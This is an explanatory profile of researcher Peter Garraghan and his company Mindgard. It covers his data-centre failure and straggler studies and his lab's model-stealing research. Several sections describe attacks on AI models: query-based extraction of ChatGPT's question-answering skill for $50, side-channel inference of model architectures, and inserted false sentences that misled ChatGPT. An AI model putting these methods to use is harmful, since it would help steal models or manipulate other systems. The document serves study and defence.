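# Peter Garraghan: research on distributed systems and AI security, and public views as founder of Mindgard

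## Garraghan, his Lancaster laboratory and Mindgard

Peter Garraghan is a professor of distributed systems at Lancaster University, in north-west England. He directs the university's Secure AI Laboratory (SEAL) and is the founder and chief science officer of Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. A distributed system is a group of computers that work on shared tasks over a network, such as the machines in a cloud data centre. Garraghan began by measuring how such systems behave, where they fail and how much energy they waste. His group later experimented with stealing AI models and protecting them. He argues publicly that AI is software, that it has security flaws like all software, and that its owners should test it continuously.

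### From data centres to AI security

Garraghan took his doctorate at the University of Leeds under Jie Xu and P. M. Townend. Researchers at the time often simulated cloud data centres using theoretical values for factors such as failure times and wasted energy, because few people had analysed real data centres. In *Holistic cloud computing environmental quantification and behavioural analysis*, Garraghan (2014) set out to supply measured values from working data centres.

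He pursued the same interest in his first years at Lancaster. The earliest project listed on his Lancaster University profile, *Professor Peter Garraghan*, is a study of stragglers that ran from September 2017 to November 2019. Stragglers are tasks that run much slower than others in the same job and so delay the whole job.

Garraghan then won a £1 million fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of science, to run from June 2021 to May 2026. He was still a lecturer at the time, according to Lancaster University's *New research fellowship aims to turn ICT sustainability on its head*, and the fellowship was to study the energy demand of large computing systems. The project started from the premise that researchers had mostly tried to make individual parts more efficient: software, servers and cooling, according to UKRI's *Reducing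 the Global ICT Footprint via Self-adaptive Large-scale ICT Systems*.

This money was for work on energy. A reader could assume that the fellowship was for AI security, because in SEAL's *Website Launch!* (2026) the laboratory introduces Garraghan as both a professor in AI security and an EPSRC fellow. The university's title for him is Professor in Distributed Systems, although a Mindgard press release in October 2025 called him "Chair Professor in AI security".

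Garraghan had publicly turned to security by the spring of 2022. In *Defending Deep Learning Infrastructure Against Model Stealing*, a talk to a Lancaster seminar on 1 April, he argued that organisations had strong commercial reasons to keep their model designs secret, and that preventing leaks was hard (Garraghan, 2022).

### Models, attacks and defences

A deep learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, the search box in a phone's photo library can find pictures of dogs even though no engineer wrote down what a dog looks like. Developers gave the program many labelled pictures, and a training procedure gradually adjusted the weights until the program's answers matched the labels. The language models behind chatbots work on the same principle, but learn from text. These models are hard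 to inspect because a security auditor cannot read several billion weights the way they would read an ordinary program, where they may find the line that lets an intruder in.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. For example, a spammer might misspell a word to get past an email filter, and the filter's makers then retrain it on the misspellings. Garraghan's first security projects concerned model extraction, or model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model's behaviour or design by observing its answers or the hardware it runs on. A firm might send a hundred thousand sentences to a rival's paid translation service and train a cheap imitation on the translations.

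Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. The techniques can be identical to a criminal's. If an airline red-teamed its customer-service chatbot, for example, the testers would try to talk the chatbot into giving a refund that company policy forbids.

Testers often use runtime testing on AI systems, which means they run the system, send it inputs and judge the outputs instead of reading its code. The brake check in a car's annual inspection works the same way. A mechanic puts the wheels on rollers, presses the pedal and measures the braking force, without needing the engineers' drawings. In both cases, the results apply to the conditions tested, so a good brake reading shows little about how the car will stop on black ice.

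A guardrail is a filter meant to block harmful inputs to a model or harmful outputs from it. If a customer asks a bank's chatbot for a neighbour's balance, the guardrail may block the question before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the customer. The filter doesn't change the model itself, so if someone finds a wording that the filter misses, the model's own training is the only remaining defence.

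### From PINCH to Mindgard

Mindgard grew out of two short Lancaster projects, both called PINCH. The first, on the risks of model stealing, ran from 1 April to 31 July 2022. The second, on assessing security threats to AI more generally, ran from 26 September 2022 to 28 February 2023.

Grants from the government's Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme (CyberASAP), which helps university researchers turn security research into businesses, almost certainly paid for both. Innovate UK KTN's *Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme (CyberASAP) reveals 2022/23 cohort* (2022) lists PINCH among the entrants, under the same full title as Lancaster's first project. The dates also match, since the rules in Innovate UK's *Cyber security academic startup accelerator programme 2022-23* (2022) required every project in that round to start on 1 April 2022 and end on 31 July.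 Each project could receive up to £32,000, which went to the university and could cover only salaries, travel and subsistence. Lancaster's award may have been lower.

Twenty-eight teams started the programme, and fifteen went on to a second phase with funding to build a proof of concept. Innovate UK KTN's *CyberASAP Announces a Record Fifteen Academic Teams* (2022) lists PINCH among the fifteen. A separate public fund for the security of connected devices paid for five of them. Innovate UK KTN, which ran the programme, did not name the five, but PINCH's funding was public in either case.

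The second phase ended with a demonstration day in London on 22 February 2023, by which time the project had become Mindgard. Innovate UK KTN's *Demo Day Programme 22/23* (2023) lists the Lancaster team as Garraghan and Neeraj Suri, who holds a chair in cybersecurity at the university and co-founded the company. They promised software that would cut risk assessment from six to nine months to sixty seconds. Their pitch did not compare what the software finds in a minute with what a team of specialists finds in half a year, so the figure is only a claim about speed.

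Accounts differ on when the project became a company. SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026) and the university both date the founding to 2022. But a profile in Innovate UK KTN's *Cyber Innovation Series 2022/23*, from shortly before the demonstration day, describes the team as still looking for investors to turn the idea into a company in the first half of 2023. Perhaps the founders registered the business in 2022 and found the money to run it later.

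Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd* dates the company's first substantial investment to 2023. It was a seed round of £3 million, or about $4 million, from the venture capital firms IQ Capital and Lakestar. Garraghan was then chief executive and chief technology officer, and a third founder, Steve Street, ran operations. In Lancaster University's announcement, Garraghan said that "key intelligence organisations around the world" had already deployed the product. He didn't name them, which is understandable with such customers, but it means outsiders can't check the claim.

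Mindgard then raised $8 million around the end of 2024, in a round led by the American firm .406 Ventures. Garraghan was still chief executive. By this time the company had settled on calling its product "Dynamic Application Security Testing for AI", according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security*. In the security industry, "dynamic" testing means testing software while it runs. The product also does automated red-teaming, in which software carries out attacks that a human tester would otherwise perform by hand.

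On 7 October 2025, Mindgard appointed James Brear, previously head of the security automation company Swimlane, as chief executive. Garraghan became chief science officer, responsible for long-term research. The company set up an American headquarters in Boston at the same time. Techstrong TV's *Navigating the AI Security Landscape with Mindgard’s Leaders* (2025), a joint interview with Garraghan and Brear later that month, listed them in their new posts.

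On 12 August 2026 the company announced a further $30 million in a Series A, the first major round after seed funding. Album VC led the round, which brought the total from three rounds to about $42 million. In the announcement, Mindgard (2026) claimed more than 150 publicly disclosed, high-impact vulnerabilities in widely used AI products, and customers among "a large number of the Fortune 2000". Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* described the customers more cautiously as "a number of globally-leading companies". Neither named a customer. The funding is decent evidence that investors expect a market for AI security testing, but it doesn't show whether the tests make anybody's system safer.

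### The overlap between laboratory and company

SEAL opened its website on 24 May 2026, a week before Garraghan's fellowship ended. SEAL's members study attacks on models and defences against them, the security of large language models, the energy use of AI, and interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model arrives at its answers. They also work on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

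SEAL's *Our Team* lists thirteen people: Garraghan, his co-director Zhengxin Yu, one postdoctoral researcher and ten doctoral students. About half of the students give AI security as their subject, while others work on energy consumption, network hardware or the cost of running AI agents. This is a respectable university group, but Mindgard describes the laboratory behind its product as the world's largest in AI security, without offering a count or comparison to support the claim.

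The company's claim to ten years of research in AI security, which the university repeats, also seems overstated. Ten years before 2024, Garraghan was finishing a thesis on data centres. The first security project on his university list of funded projects is PINCH, in 2022. According to a profile by Innovate UK KTN, the wider team, including doctoral students, spent two to three years making the research ready for sale. The university list omits unfunded work, and Suri's own security research may go back further, so the claim could be loosely true. But the work that became the product seems to date from about 2020.

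Two of the doctoral students, William Hackett and Lewis Birch, are also founding engineers at Mindgard. Hackett's research includes PINCH and methods for getting past guardrails, and Birch works on model extraction. SEAL credits both with reporting vulnerabilities that affected Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The laboratory also counts Mindgard as an industry partner. Such arrangements are common when a university group founds a company, and they have the advantage of letting students attack systems that people use. But a SEAL paper and a Mindgard report that reach the same conclusion are not two independent confirmations, because the same people may have done both.

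Garraghan has also contributed to public policy in both roles. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Mindgard to study recommendations for dealing with cyber security risks to AI. Garraghan (2024), in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, signed the resulting report as the company's chief executive and chief technology officer and as a Lancaster professor. The report appeared in February 2024, the same month that a national research hub on "edge AI" began work. Edge AI runs where the data originate, such as on a camera or a factory sensor, instead of on a central server. Garraghan and Suri, both founders of Mindgard, lead Lancaster's share of this public research. Lancaster University's *Edge AI hub receives £500k funding for research into cyber threats* describes that share as research on cyber risks to AI.

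Garraghan has a financial interest in the testing he recommends because he is the founder and an officer of Mindgard, which sells it. Lancaster University also has an interest in the company, having supported it with innovation funding and presented it as a prime example of turning research into business. The university's web pages are therefore more reliable on positions and dates than on whether the technology is "world-class". Garraghan's data-centre measurements from the start of his career predate the company and are free of that interest.

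## Measurements of large computing systems in use

Garraghan's early papers describe data centres using the logs that servers and scheduling software produce. A typical entry gives a time, a machine, a task and an event, such as a start or a crash. The researchers counted events across millions of entries from systems that companies were already using, rather than setting up an experiment.

Operators of large computing systems usually keep their logs confidential, but Google published one that covers 12,532 servers for 29 days from 1 May 2011. Several of Garraghan's papers rely on it.

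### Failures in a Google cluster

*An Empirical Failure-Analysis of a Large-Scale Cloud Computing Environment* (Garraghan, Townend and Xu, 2014) used Google's log to measure how often tasks and servers failed and how long they took to recover. The log was about 400 gigabytes, so the team built a 50-machine cluster to search it. They calculated durations by subtracting timestamps. For example, a task's time to failure was the time from when the scheduler placed it on a server to when it crashed.

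About 3.3% of the more than 25 million tasks crashed at least once. The log contains over 13 million crashes, or roughly sixteen for each task that crashed. Google's scheduler restarted failed tasks automatically, so a program with a bug could crash, restart and crash again for days. In extreme cases the scheduler resubmitted a single task more than 40,000 times.

Servers dropped out of the cluster 8,954 times, or about 308 times a day. This interrupted 59,583 running tasks, a tiny number compared with the number of software crashes. Most servers came back within half an hour, but some took days.

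The server figure is an upper limit, because Google's log records the same event when a server breaks down and when an engineer removes it for maintenance. Garraghan and colleagues couldn't separate the two, so they counted every removal as a failure.

In their figures for "production" tasks, the cluster's high-priority work, a single user caused just under 65% of the failures. Those tasks all failed on the third day, within a minute of starting. A simulation built on that failure rate would mostly reproduce one user's failures from one day.

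### How a few slow tasks delay many jobs

A job finishes only when its last task finishes. Suppose a retailer splits a year of sales records among 100 servers and has each add up its share. If 99 servers take one minute and the last takes ten, the retailer waits ten minutes.

If each task is slow with probability p, and a job consists of n tasks running in parallel, the probability that at least one slow task delays the job is

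1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.01 and n = 100, each task has a 99% chance of running normally, so the chance that all hundred do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases the job is late. The chance of a delay would be just under 10% with ten tasks, and a delay would be almost certain with a thousand. Splitting a job into more tasks makes each one shorter but also makes a straggler more likely.

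The formula assumes that tasks are independent, meaning that one task being slow doesn't change the chance that another is. Real tasks often share a server, a network link or a file system. Ouyang, Garraghan and colleagues point out in *An Approach for Modeling and Ranking Node-level Stragglers in Cloud Datacenters* that an unexpectedly slow server turns its tasks into stragglers. In the extreme case, all hundred tasks run on one server that is slow 1% of the time, so they are all slow together and the job is late 1% of the time instead of 63%.

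In *Straggler Root-Cause and Impact Analysis for Massive-scale Virtualized Cloud Datacenters* (2019), Garraghan, Ouyang and Yang counted stragglers in Google's log and in the records of an e-commerce company they could not name. They defined a straggler as a task that took at least 1.5 times the median task time for its job. They looked only at batch jobs, which process data without a user waiting.

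| | Google | E-commerce company |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 12,532 | 2,841 |
| Period | 29 days | 14 days |
| Jobs studied | 3,043 | 875 |
| Tasks in those jobs | about 250,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Stragglers, as a share of tasks | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Delayed jobs | 38% | 49% |
| Typical delay | 865 seconds | 12 seconds |

These counts allow a rough check of the formula. The average Google job in the sample had 83 tasks. With p = 0.065 and n = 83, the formula predicts a delay in more than 99% of jobs, but the researchers found delays in 38%. For the e-commerce company, where the average job had about 1,400 tasks, the formula predicts a delay in practically every job.

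Job sizes may explain part of the gap, because a few very large jobs can raise the average while many small ones are not delayed. Stragglers probably also cluster in the same jobs, since each delayed job had about 14 of them at Google and 99 at the e-commerce company. The published totals don't show how much each factor contributes. The formula explains well why rare slowness can delay many jobs, but it doesn't reliably predict how many will be late.

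The share of delayed jobs also depends on how a straggler is defined. When the researchers compared tasks with the job's mean instead of its median, the e-commerce company's share rose from 49% to 59%.

### Looking for causes in the records

The e-commerce company's engineers wanted to know why the worst stragglers occurred. The 1.5-times rule would have flagged about 890,000 tasks a day on the company's larger cluster of over 12,000 servers, far too many to investigate. They therefore measured how long each task took per unit of data and kept only those at least ten times slower than the average for their job, which left 7,319 tasks over 20 days.

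Garraghan and colleagues looked for causes by reading several kinds of log by hand for each case. They attribute 30% of the extreme stragglers to overloaded processors, 23% to overloaded disks, 23% to a file system that received more requests than it could handle, 14% to lost network traffic, 7% to hardware faults and 3% to uneven distribution of the data. The last figure is low partly because dividing by the amount of data screens out many tasks that were slow only because they had more to process.

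The paper reports that about 59% of the extreme stragglers ran on servers whose processors were at least 80% busy, but its own daily counts give 3,174 out of 7,319, or 43%. Neither figure is enough to show that overload slowed these tasks, because the paper doesn't give the same share for tasks that ran at normal speed. If 43% of those also ran on busy servers, a busy processor would not help explain why a task was slow.

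Operating records are very good for finding out how often something happens, what tends to happen alongside it and how much it affects a system at full scale, but they usually can't show what causes it. At Google, for instance, stragglers added about 2.5% to the computing hours the system needed, which no university laboratory could have measured on its own machines. But to show that overload causes stragglers, someone would have to intervene, for example by moving a random half of the tasks to idle servers and checking whether fewer of them ran slowly.

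On a small cluster of 50 machines, Garraghan and colleagues created stragglers by giving some tasks much more data than others, then tested software meant to detect them early. With short database queries, it caught 96% of the stragglers, on average 11% of the way through the task. With a longer word-counting job, it caught 78%, and only 38% of the way through. Uneven data caused only 3% of the extreme stragglers at the e-commerce company, so the test shows little about how well the software would detect the common kinds.

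Records from one operator are also weak evidence about another. The typical delay was about seventy times longer at Google than at the e-commerce company, mainly because Google's batch jobs ran longer. Stragglers appeared on 65% of Google's servers and on nearly all of the other company's. Google's log dates from 2011, so its systems today could differ just as much, as could a third operator's.

Garraghan, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2018) give a more general explanation for failures in large clouds in *Emergent Failures*. They argue that some come from interactions between parts that designers did not foresee and that show up only while the system runs. Their best example is a 2017 Amazon outage. Amazon's storage service had grown so much that restarting it and checking its data took longer than expected. Other services that depended on it built up a backlog in the meantime and then needed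 extra time to recover.

The example makes the idea plausible, but the paper contains no new measurements and does not estimate how common such failures are. It discusses accidents but not attackers or the security of AI models.

### Sharing processors between deep learning jobs

Garraghan's group later applied the same approach to the machines that train deep learning models. Most training uses graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Standard scheduling software gives each job its own GPU, even if the job leaves it idle half the time.

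*Horus* (Yeung, Borowiec and colleagues, 2021) examined a month of records for 398 jobs on a cluster of more than 500 machines run by a large e-commerce company. On average, the jobs kept their GPUs busy 51% of the time. A GPU counts as busy when any calculation is running on it, however little of the chip it uses, so more than 49% of capacity was probably unused.

Putting two jobs on one GPU is the obvious remedy, but the jobs then slow each other down. Records of jobs that never shared a GPU don't include this slowdown, so the researchers ran about 600 combinations of jobs on two types of GPU and compared each job's time with its time alone. Two jobs that each needed less than half of the GPU usually took at most 1.5 times as long as they did alone. When their combined demand exceeded the GPU's capacity, they took between 1.5 and 3 times as long.

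The group used these results to build Horus, a scheduler that estimates a job's demand before the job starts. It bases the estimate on the model's design, mainly the number of arithmetic operations the model requires. It then places the job on the GPU with the lowest predicted memory pressure and interference.

The researchers tested Horus on 12 GPUs with two sets of 100 jobs, repeating each run five times. It finished the set with more long jobs in 204 minutes, compared with 307 minutes for a scheduler that allowed no GPU sharing. The gain on the set with more short jobs was about 20%. Individual jobs ran more slowly than they would have alone but spent less time in the queue. Because the researchers gave every scheduler the same jobs on the same machines, they can attribute the difference to the scheduler, which they could not have done from a log alone.

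The group also replayed the 398 recorded jobs in a simulation of 128 machines with eight GPUs each, where Horus cut the average wait by about two thirds. I put less weight on this result because they assumed in the simulation that slowdown rises linearly with combined demand, although their own measurements were no longer linear once demand exceeded one GPU.

### Energy use

Failures also waste electricity. If a server breaks down ten hours into a task, the task has to start again, and the energy for those ten hours is lost. Garraghan, Solis Moreno and Townend (2014), in *An Analysis of Failure-Related Energy Waste in a Large-Scale Cloud Environment*, studied this waste in a cloud of more than 12,500 servers. In the failure study of the same year, Garraghan and colleagues found that the energy wasted each day correlated with the number of server failures (0.77, where 1 is a perfect match).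 They had no meter readings from Google, so they estimated the energy by matching each type of server to published benchmarks of power use.

Garraghan's energy fellowship was a response to the rebound effect, in which people use more computing as it becomes more efficient, so total energy use can still rise. Faster networks and better screens, for example, lead people to stream more video at higher resolution. Garraghan therefore proposed systems that adjust their work to the energy available, so that a data centre that relied on wind power would slow down on a windless evening.

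According to UKRI's grant summary, the project will cut energy use by 25–50% "with no software performance penalty". This is hard to reconcile with Lancaster University's announcement, in which Garraghan accepts a temporary change in performance as a necessary trade-off.

The findings on the grant's public record are more modest than the promise. The project found that estimates of computing's energy use rest on different assumptions and on a few original sources that later publications cite repeatedly, so ten reports with the same figure may all go back to one estimate. The record also mentions techniques for making machine learning more energy-efficient, but it doesn't include a measured cut of 25–50%.

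The fellowship also paid for an experiment on language models. In *Green Prompting*, Adamska, Smirnova and colleagues (2025) sent 297,000 requests to three small open models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Vicuna 7B) and measured the energy a single GPU used for each answer. The requests included questions, writing tasks and reviews to be labelled as positive or negative. The average answer used 547 to 727 joules, depending on the model, roughly what a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute.

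Energy use correlated strongly with the length of the answer (0.9) but only weakly with the length of the prompt (0.08 to 0.19). A good causal explanation for the first result is that a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires more computation. Vicuna sometimes got stuck repeating a single emoji until it reached the token limit, which used a lot of energy for a useless answer.

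The second result may not hold for very long prompts. All three models received the same prompts, which had to fit within Vicuna's limit of 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. The researchers also sent requests one at a time, whereas commercial services usually process many together on much larger models. The joule figures are therefore a poor guide to how much energy a commercial chatbot uses.

Adamska and colleagues also report that certain keywords are associated with energy savings of up to 60%, but the evidence for this is much weaker. For Mistral, writing tasks that contained the word "analyse" used the most energy of any keyword group, averaging 1,619 joules. However, those 33 requests seem to be three prompts, each repeated under eleven settings. The word also appeared in every review-labelling prompt, and those averaged only 169 joules because the answer was a single label. The task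 probably explains the difference better than the word does. To test the word's effect, the researchers would have to change only that word in a prompt and measure again.

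## Laboratory experiments on stealing and protecting models

Horus used a model's design to predict how a job would load a GPU. An attacker can do the reverse and infer a model's design by observing the hardware. Information that leaks from running hardware, such as timing or memory traffic, is called a side channel. A household electricity meter is an everyday example, since a burglar could read it to tell whether anyone is home.

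An attacker can also steal a model through its answers, which requires only an account with the service.

Researchers score both kinds of theft by fidelity, which is how closely the result matches the target. When an attacker copies answers, fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, even when that answer is wrong. When an attacker infers a design, fidelity is how closely the inferred architecture (the types and order of the model's layers) matches the real one.

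### Three attacks on 92 models

Researchers had mostly tested each extraction attack on a few models and one kind of hardware, so it was hard to tell why an attack succeeded in one study and failed in another. *PINCH* (Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues, 2022), which Garraghan co-wrote, describes software that runs attacks automatically on many models and machines. The project later became Mindgard. The revised paper of January 2023 covers 92 target models, built from 21 architectures and four image datasets.

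In KnockOffNets, one of the three attacks, the attacker sends the target model thousands of images, records the labels it returns, and trains a new model of the same architecture on the labelled images. The attack worked best on DenseNet161, an image classifier with a fairly conventional design.

| Images | Categories | Queries | Queries per category | Fidelity for DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
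| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR100 (small colour photos) | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet (larger photos, a subset) | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80 | 0.29 |

Fidelity fell as the images became more complex and the categories more numerous. But the attacker also had far fewer answers per category to learn from, so the 0.29 partly reflects the number of queries sent. More queries generally raised fidelity, and an attacker who sent more than 80,000 could probably do better. The set-up otherwise favoured the attacker, who knew the target's architecture, had images similar to its training data and faced no limit on queries.

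Newer architectures resisted the attack better. A vision transformer, an image model built on the same principle as modern language models, resisted it most, with fidelity between 0.0 and 0.18. Hackett and colleagues conclude that a complex architecture can by itself hinder an attacker.

The failure was probably in training the copy, which is a less reassuring explanation. With ten handwritten digits, random guessing would match the target about 10% of the time, so a copy that scores at most 0.18 has learned almost nothing. Vision transformers need a lot of data when trained from scratch, and KnockOffNets starts with an untrained copy. A thief who started from one of the many free trained models might have succeeded with the same answers from the target.

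DeepSniffer, the second attack, infers a model's architecture from a GPU's timing and memory traffic. It reached a fidelity of 0.78 for DenseNet161 on one type of GPU and 0.71 on another. It did badly on newer models because it sorts what it observes into seven types of layer, and those models contain other types. Someone could add the missing types and retrain it.

The software used to run the model affected the results as much as the model itself. On VGG16, an older image classifier, DeepSniffer's fidelity was 0.64 when the model ran on PyTorch, a common deep learning framework, but −28.76 when it ran on TensorFlow, a rival framework. TensorFlow sends the GPU extra instructions, which DeepSniffer misclassified as layers, so it inferred a model many times longer than the real one. Hackett and colleagues again suggest retraining the attack.

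DeepRecon, the third attack, monitors a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same machine share. It picks the most similar architecture from a list of known ones. Averaged over four processors, it identified the DenseNet family 84% of the time but never identified the exact version more than 52% of the time. Across all models, it identified the right family 32% of the time on the oldest and weakest processor and 84% of the time on the most powerful.

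A newer version of TensorFlow made DeepRecon less accurate on three of the processors. On the fourth, DeepRecon recognised several of the newer designs with high accuracy, including the vision transformer that had almost completely resisted KnockOffNets. This is the study's best reason not to assume that a model is safe because it resists an old attack, since the attacks that the transformer had withstood were designed for other models.

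These results also give some support to Garraghan's argument for continuous testing. Changing the processor, framework or framework version changed what an attacker could learn about the same architecture, so a test from before the change may no longer apply. But the side-channel attacks require unusual access, which a customer using a chatbot over the internet does not have. For DeepSniffer, an attacker must measure the GPU's activity, and for DeepRecon, they must run a program on the same machine as the model.

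Hackett and colleagues also tested whether a stolen copy helps with further attacks. They copied two small models, one trained on digits and one on the faces of ten celebrities, and used the copies to reconstruct a typical image of each category. The reconstructed faces had roughly the right shape, with the eyes and mouth in the right places. But the reconstruction started from a picture of a random face, so some of those features may have been there from the beginning, which makes the result weaker evidence of a privacy leak.

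An extracted model also differs from the original. On CIFAR100, three copies were 44–48% accurate, compared with 54–61% for their targets, and they differed internally from the targets even where their answers matched.

### Copying one skill of ChatGPT

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) moved from image classifiers to a commercial language model, OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. They copied its ability to pick out the phrase in a short passage that answers a question. They took the questions from SQuAD, a public collection of about 100,000 questions with human-written answers.

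ChatGPT returned usable answers to 83,335 of 100,000 requests, and the rest failed or produced unusable replies. Collecting the answers took 48 hours and cost $50. The group trained six small language models on 76,130 of the answers and kept the other 7,205 for testing.

The best copy, RoBERTa Large, gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT on 73% of the questions. Measured against the human answers, it was right 75% of the time and ChatGPT was right 74% of the time.

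The 73% is weak evidence of a successful theft, given the results from the control models. Birch and colleagues also trained the same six models on SQuAD's human answers, without any output from ChatGPT. These controls were at most about 10% less similar to ChatGPT than the copies were. RoBERTa Large must therefore have matched ChatGPT on at least 62% of the questions without copying it. Two systems that are each right about three quarters of the time often agree because they both found the right answer.

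So copying can account for only about ten points of the 73%. The control models were about as accurate as the copies, so in this experiment the attacker gained little over using the free human answers. The method would be more useful for a skill where no such answers exist. The group estimated that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600 for the same work.

According to the paper, the copies were "100x smaller" than ChatGPT. But its own parameter counts (parameters are the weights and other numbers a model learns) are 14 to 123 million for the small models and 175 billion for ChatGPT, which makes the copies between about 1,400 and 12,500 times smaller. Those counts are also doubtful. RoBERTa Large has about 355 million parameters, which would make it roughly 500 times smaller, and 175 billion is the size OpenAI published for an earlier model, GPT-3. The "100x" error understates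 the result, since a smaller copy is more impressive.

Birch and colleagues then tested an attack on the copy before using it on ChatGPT. The attack adds a false sentence to a passage to mislead the model reading it. In their example, the passage said the Woods Hole Research Center had found that the Amazon forest could survive only three years of drought. The added sentence credited Stark Industries with the same prediction about the "Bezos forest". When asked who had made the prediction about the Amazon, ChatGPT answered Stark Industries.

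Such sentences misled ChatGPT 26% of the time at first. The group then generated more, selected those that worked best on the copy and sent them to ChatGPT, and the success rate rose by 11%. This probably means 11 percentage points, to about 37%, rather than a relative increase to 29%, because the chart of the results has a scale up to 70%.

The increase is decent evidence that weaknesses found in one model can carry over to another, but it doesn't show that stealing from ChatGPT helped. The improved sentences misled the control model, which was trained on human answers, about as easily as they misled the copy. The group did not report how well sentences selected using the control model would have worked against ChatGPT. If they had worked equally well, the attacker would not have needed to make the copy.

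Lancaster University's press release, *AI researchers expose critical vulnerabilities within major LLMs* (2023), claims much more than these measurements support. It describes copying "chunks" of language models in under a week for as little as $50. The time and price are right, but the group never obtained any part of ChatGPT itself, only its answers to one kind of question, which reveal neither its weights nor its architecture.

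The release also warns that attackers could expose confidential information or bypass guardrails. Birch and colleagues tested neither, and the only harm they measured was wrong answers about short passages. The release claims that a copy lets attackers look for vulnerabilities without detection. This is true once they have the copy, but OpenAI could see the 100,000 requests used to make it.

Garraghan, then Mindgard's chief executive, called the discovery "scientifically fascinating, but extremely worrying" in the release. It does seem scientifically fascinating, but the worry would be better supported if the same method were shown to copy something that wasn't already available for free.

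### Hiding a model's design from the hardware

The group's defence against side-channel attacks uses a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for a particular chip and can usually arrange the same arithmetic in many ways. In *Compilation as a Defense*, Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023) let a compiler try up to 500 arrangements to find faster ones. The model's answers should stay the same, but its memory traffic, which DeepSniffer uses to recognise layers, changes.

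They tested the idea on four models with 8 to 124 million parameters: two image classifiers, an object detector and a language model. DeepSniffer's fidelity fell from 0.222 to 0.126 (43%) for the object detector and from 0.168 to 0.101 (40%) for the classifier DenseNet121. The attack had failed on the language model from the start because it couldn't recognize its layers.

The starting values matter more than the percentages. DeepSniffer had scored above 0.7 on a larger DenseNet in the earlier study, but here it scored below 0.23 before the defence began. The newer GPU and different software had probably weakened the attack more than the defence did.

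The search took 83 GPU-hours for all four models, or about 21 each. That is a lot of computing time for a small model, although the owner also gets a faster model.

In their two-page paper, Trawicki and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They tried one attack on one type of GPU, and their attacker didn't adapt to the defence. A real attacker could compile some models in the same way and retrain DeepSniffer on them. The defence also doesn't prevent attacks like Model Leeching, because attackers can still query a compiled model.

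### Extraction in 2025 and 2026

Copying a model's behaviour through its answers has become a more important threat than stealing its parameters. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that recovering every parameter of a model with billions of them is still impractical. However, attackers can recover some components, and they can copy behaviour with ordinary queries. The survey cites Model Leeching as an example of such copying.

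AI companies usually call this distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is about distilling somebody else's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

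The accusations had grown by September 2026. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based laboratories and linked the largest to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* attributed 151 million queries to Alibaba, roughly 1,800 times the number of usable answers in Model Leeching.

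The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. At least one detail in the advisory is wrong. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

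Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, rejected Anthropic's charge against Alibaba in June. He said distillation was widely used and called the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Anthropic can count the queries to its own service, so its figures are good evidence of large-scale copying, even though it has a commercial interest in the complaint and outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts. The counts don't measure how much the copying improved the rival models. Measuring that would require a control model trained in the same way without the copied answers, which Model Leeching had.

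The agencies advise AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they receive. Academic tests of altered answers are not very encouraging. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) had an attacker copy GPT-4.1's medical, financial and legal knowledge with 500 queries. Without a defence, the copy agreed with the original on 44.0% of test questions. An older method that adds errors to the answers lowered this only to 42.6%, and on one financial test it raised the agreement.

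Their own defence did better, at 37.8%. It steers suspected copiers towards true but useless facts, such as obsolete medical theories, so that they waste their queries. None of 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered it.

The defence works best when the attacker chooses each question based on the previous answer. Dai and Dong found that it had almost no effect against a fixed list of questions, like the one in Model Leeching. It lowered agreement by only about one point when the attacker spread 500 queries over 20 separate sessions, and an operation with 24,000 accounts could open far more sessions.

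## The public case for testing AI as software

A defence that works against one pattern of queries can fail against another, and the owner may find this out only by testing it with attacks. Garraghan has argued for such testing in interviews, talks and press statements since 2023. These differ partly because he was addressing investors in some and engineers in others.

### From "AI is software" to continuous testing

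"AI is still essentially software and data running on hardware," Garraghan told Maddyness in March 2024. He concluded that companies could keep and update their existing security processes. That August, in *Companies’ own AI applications are ‘a huge cybersecurity problem’*, he gave Robarts the rule of thumb of replacing the word "AI" with "software". A manager wondering whether to connect an untested AI to the customer database can ask the same about untested software, and the answer is obviously no.

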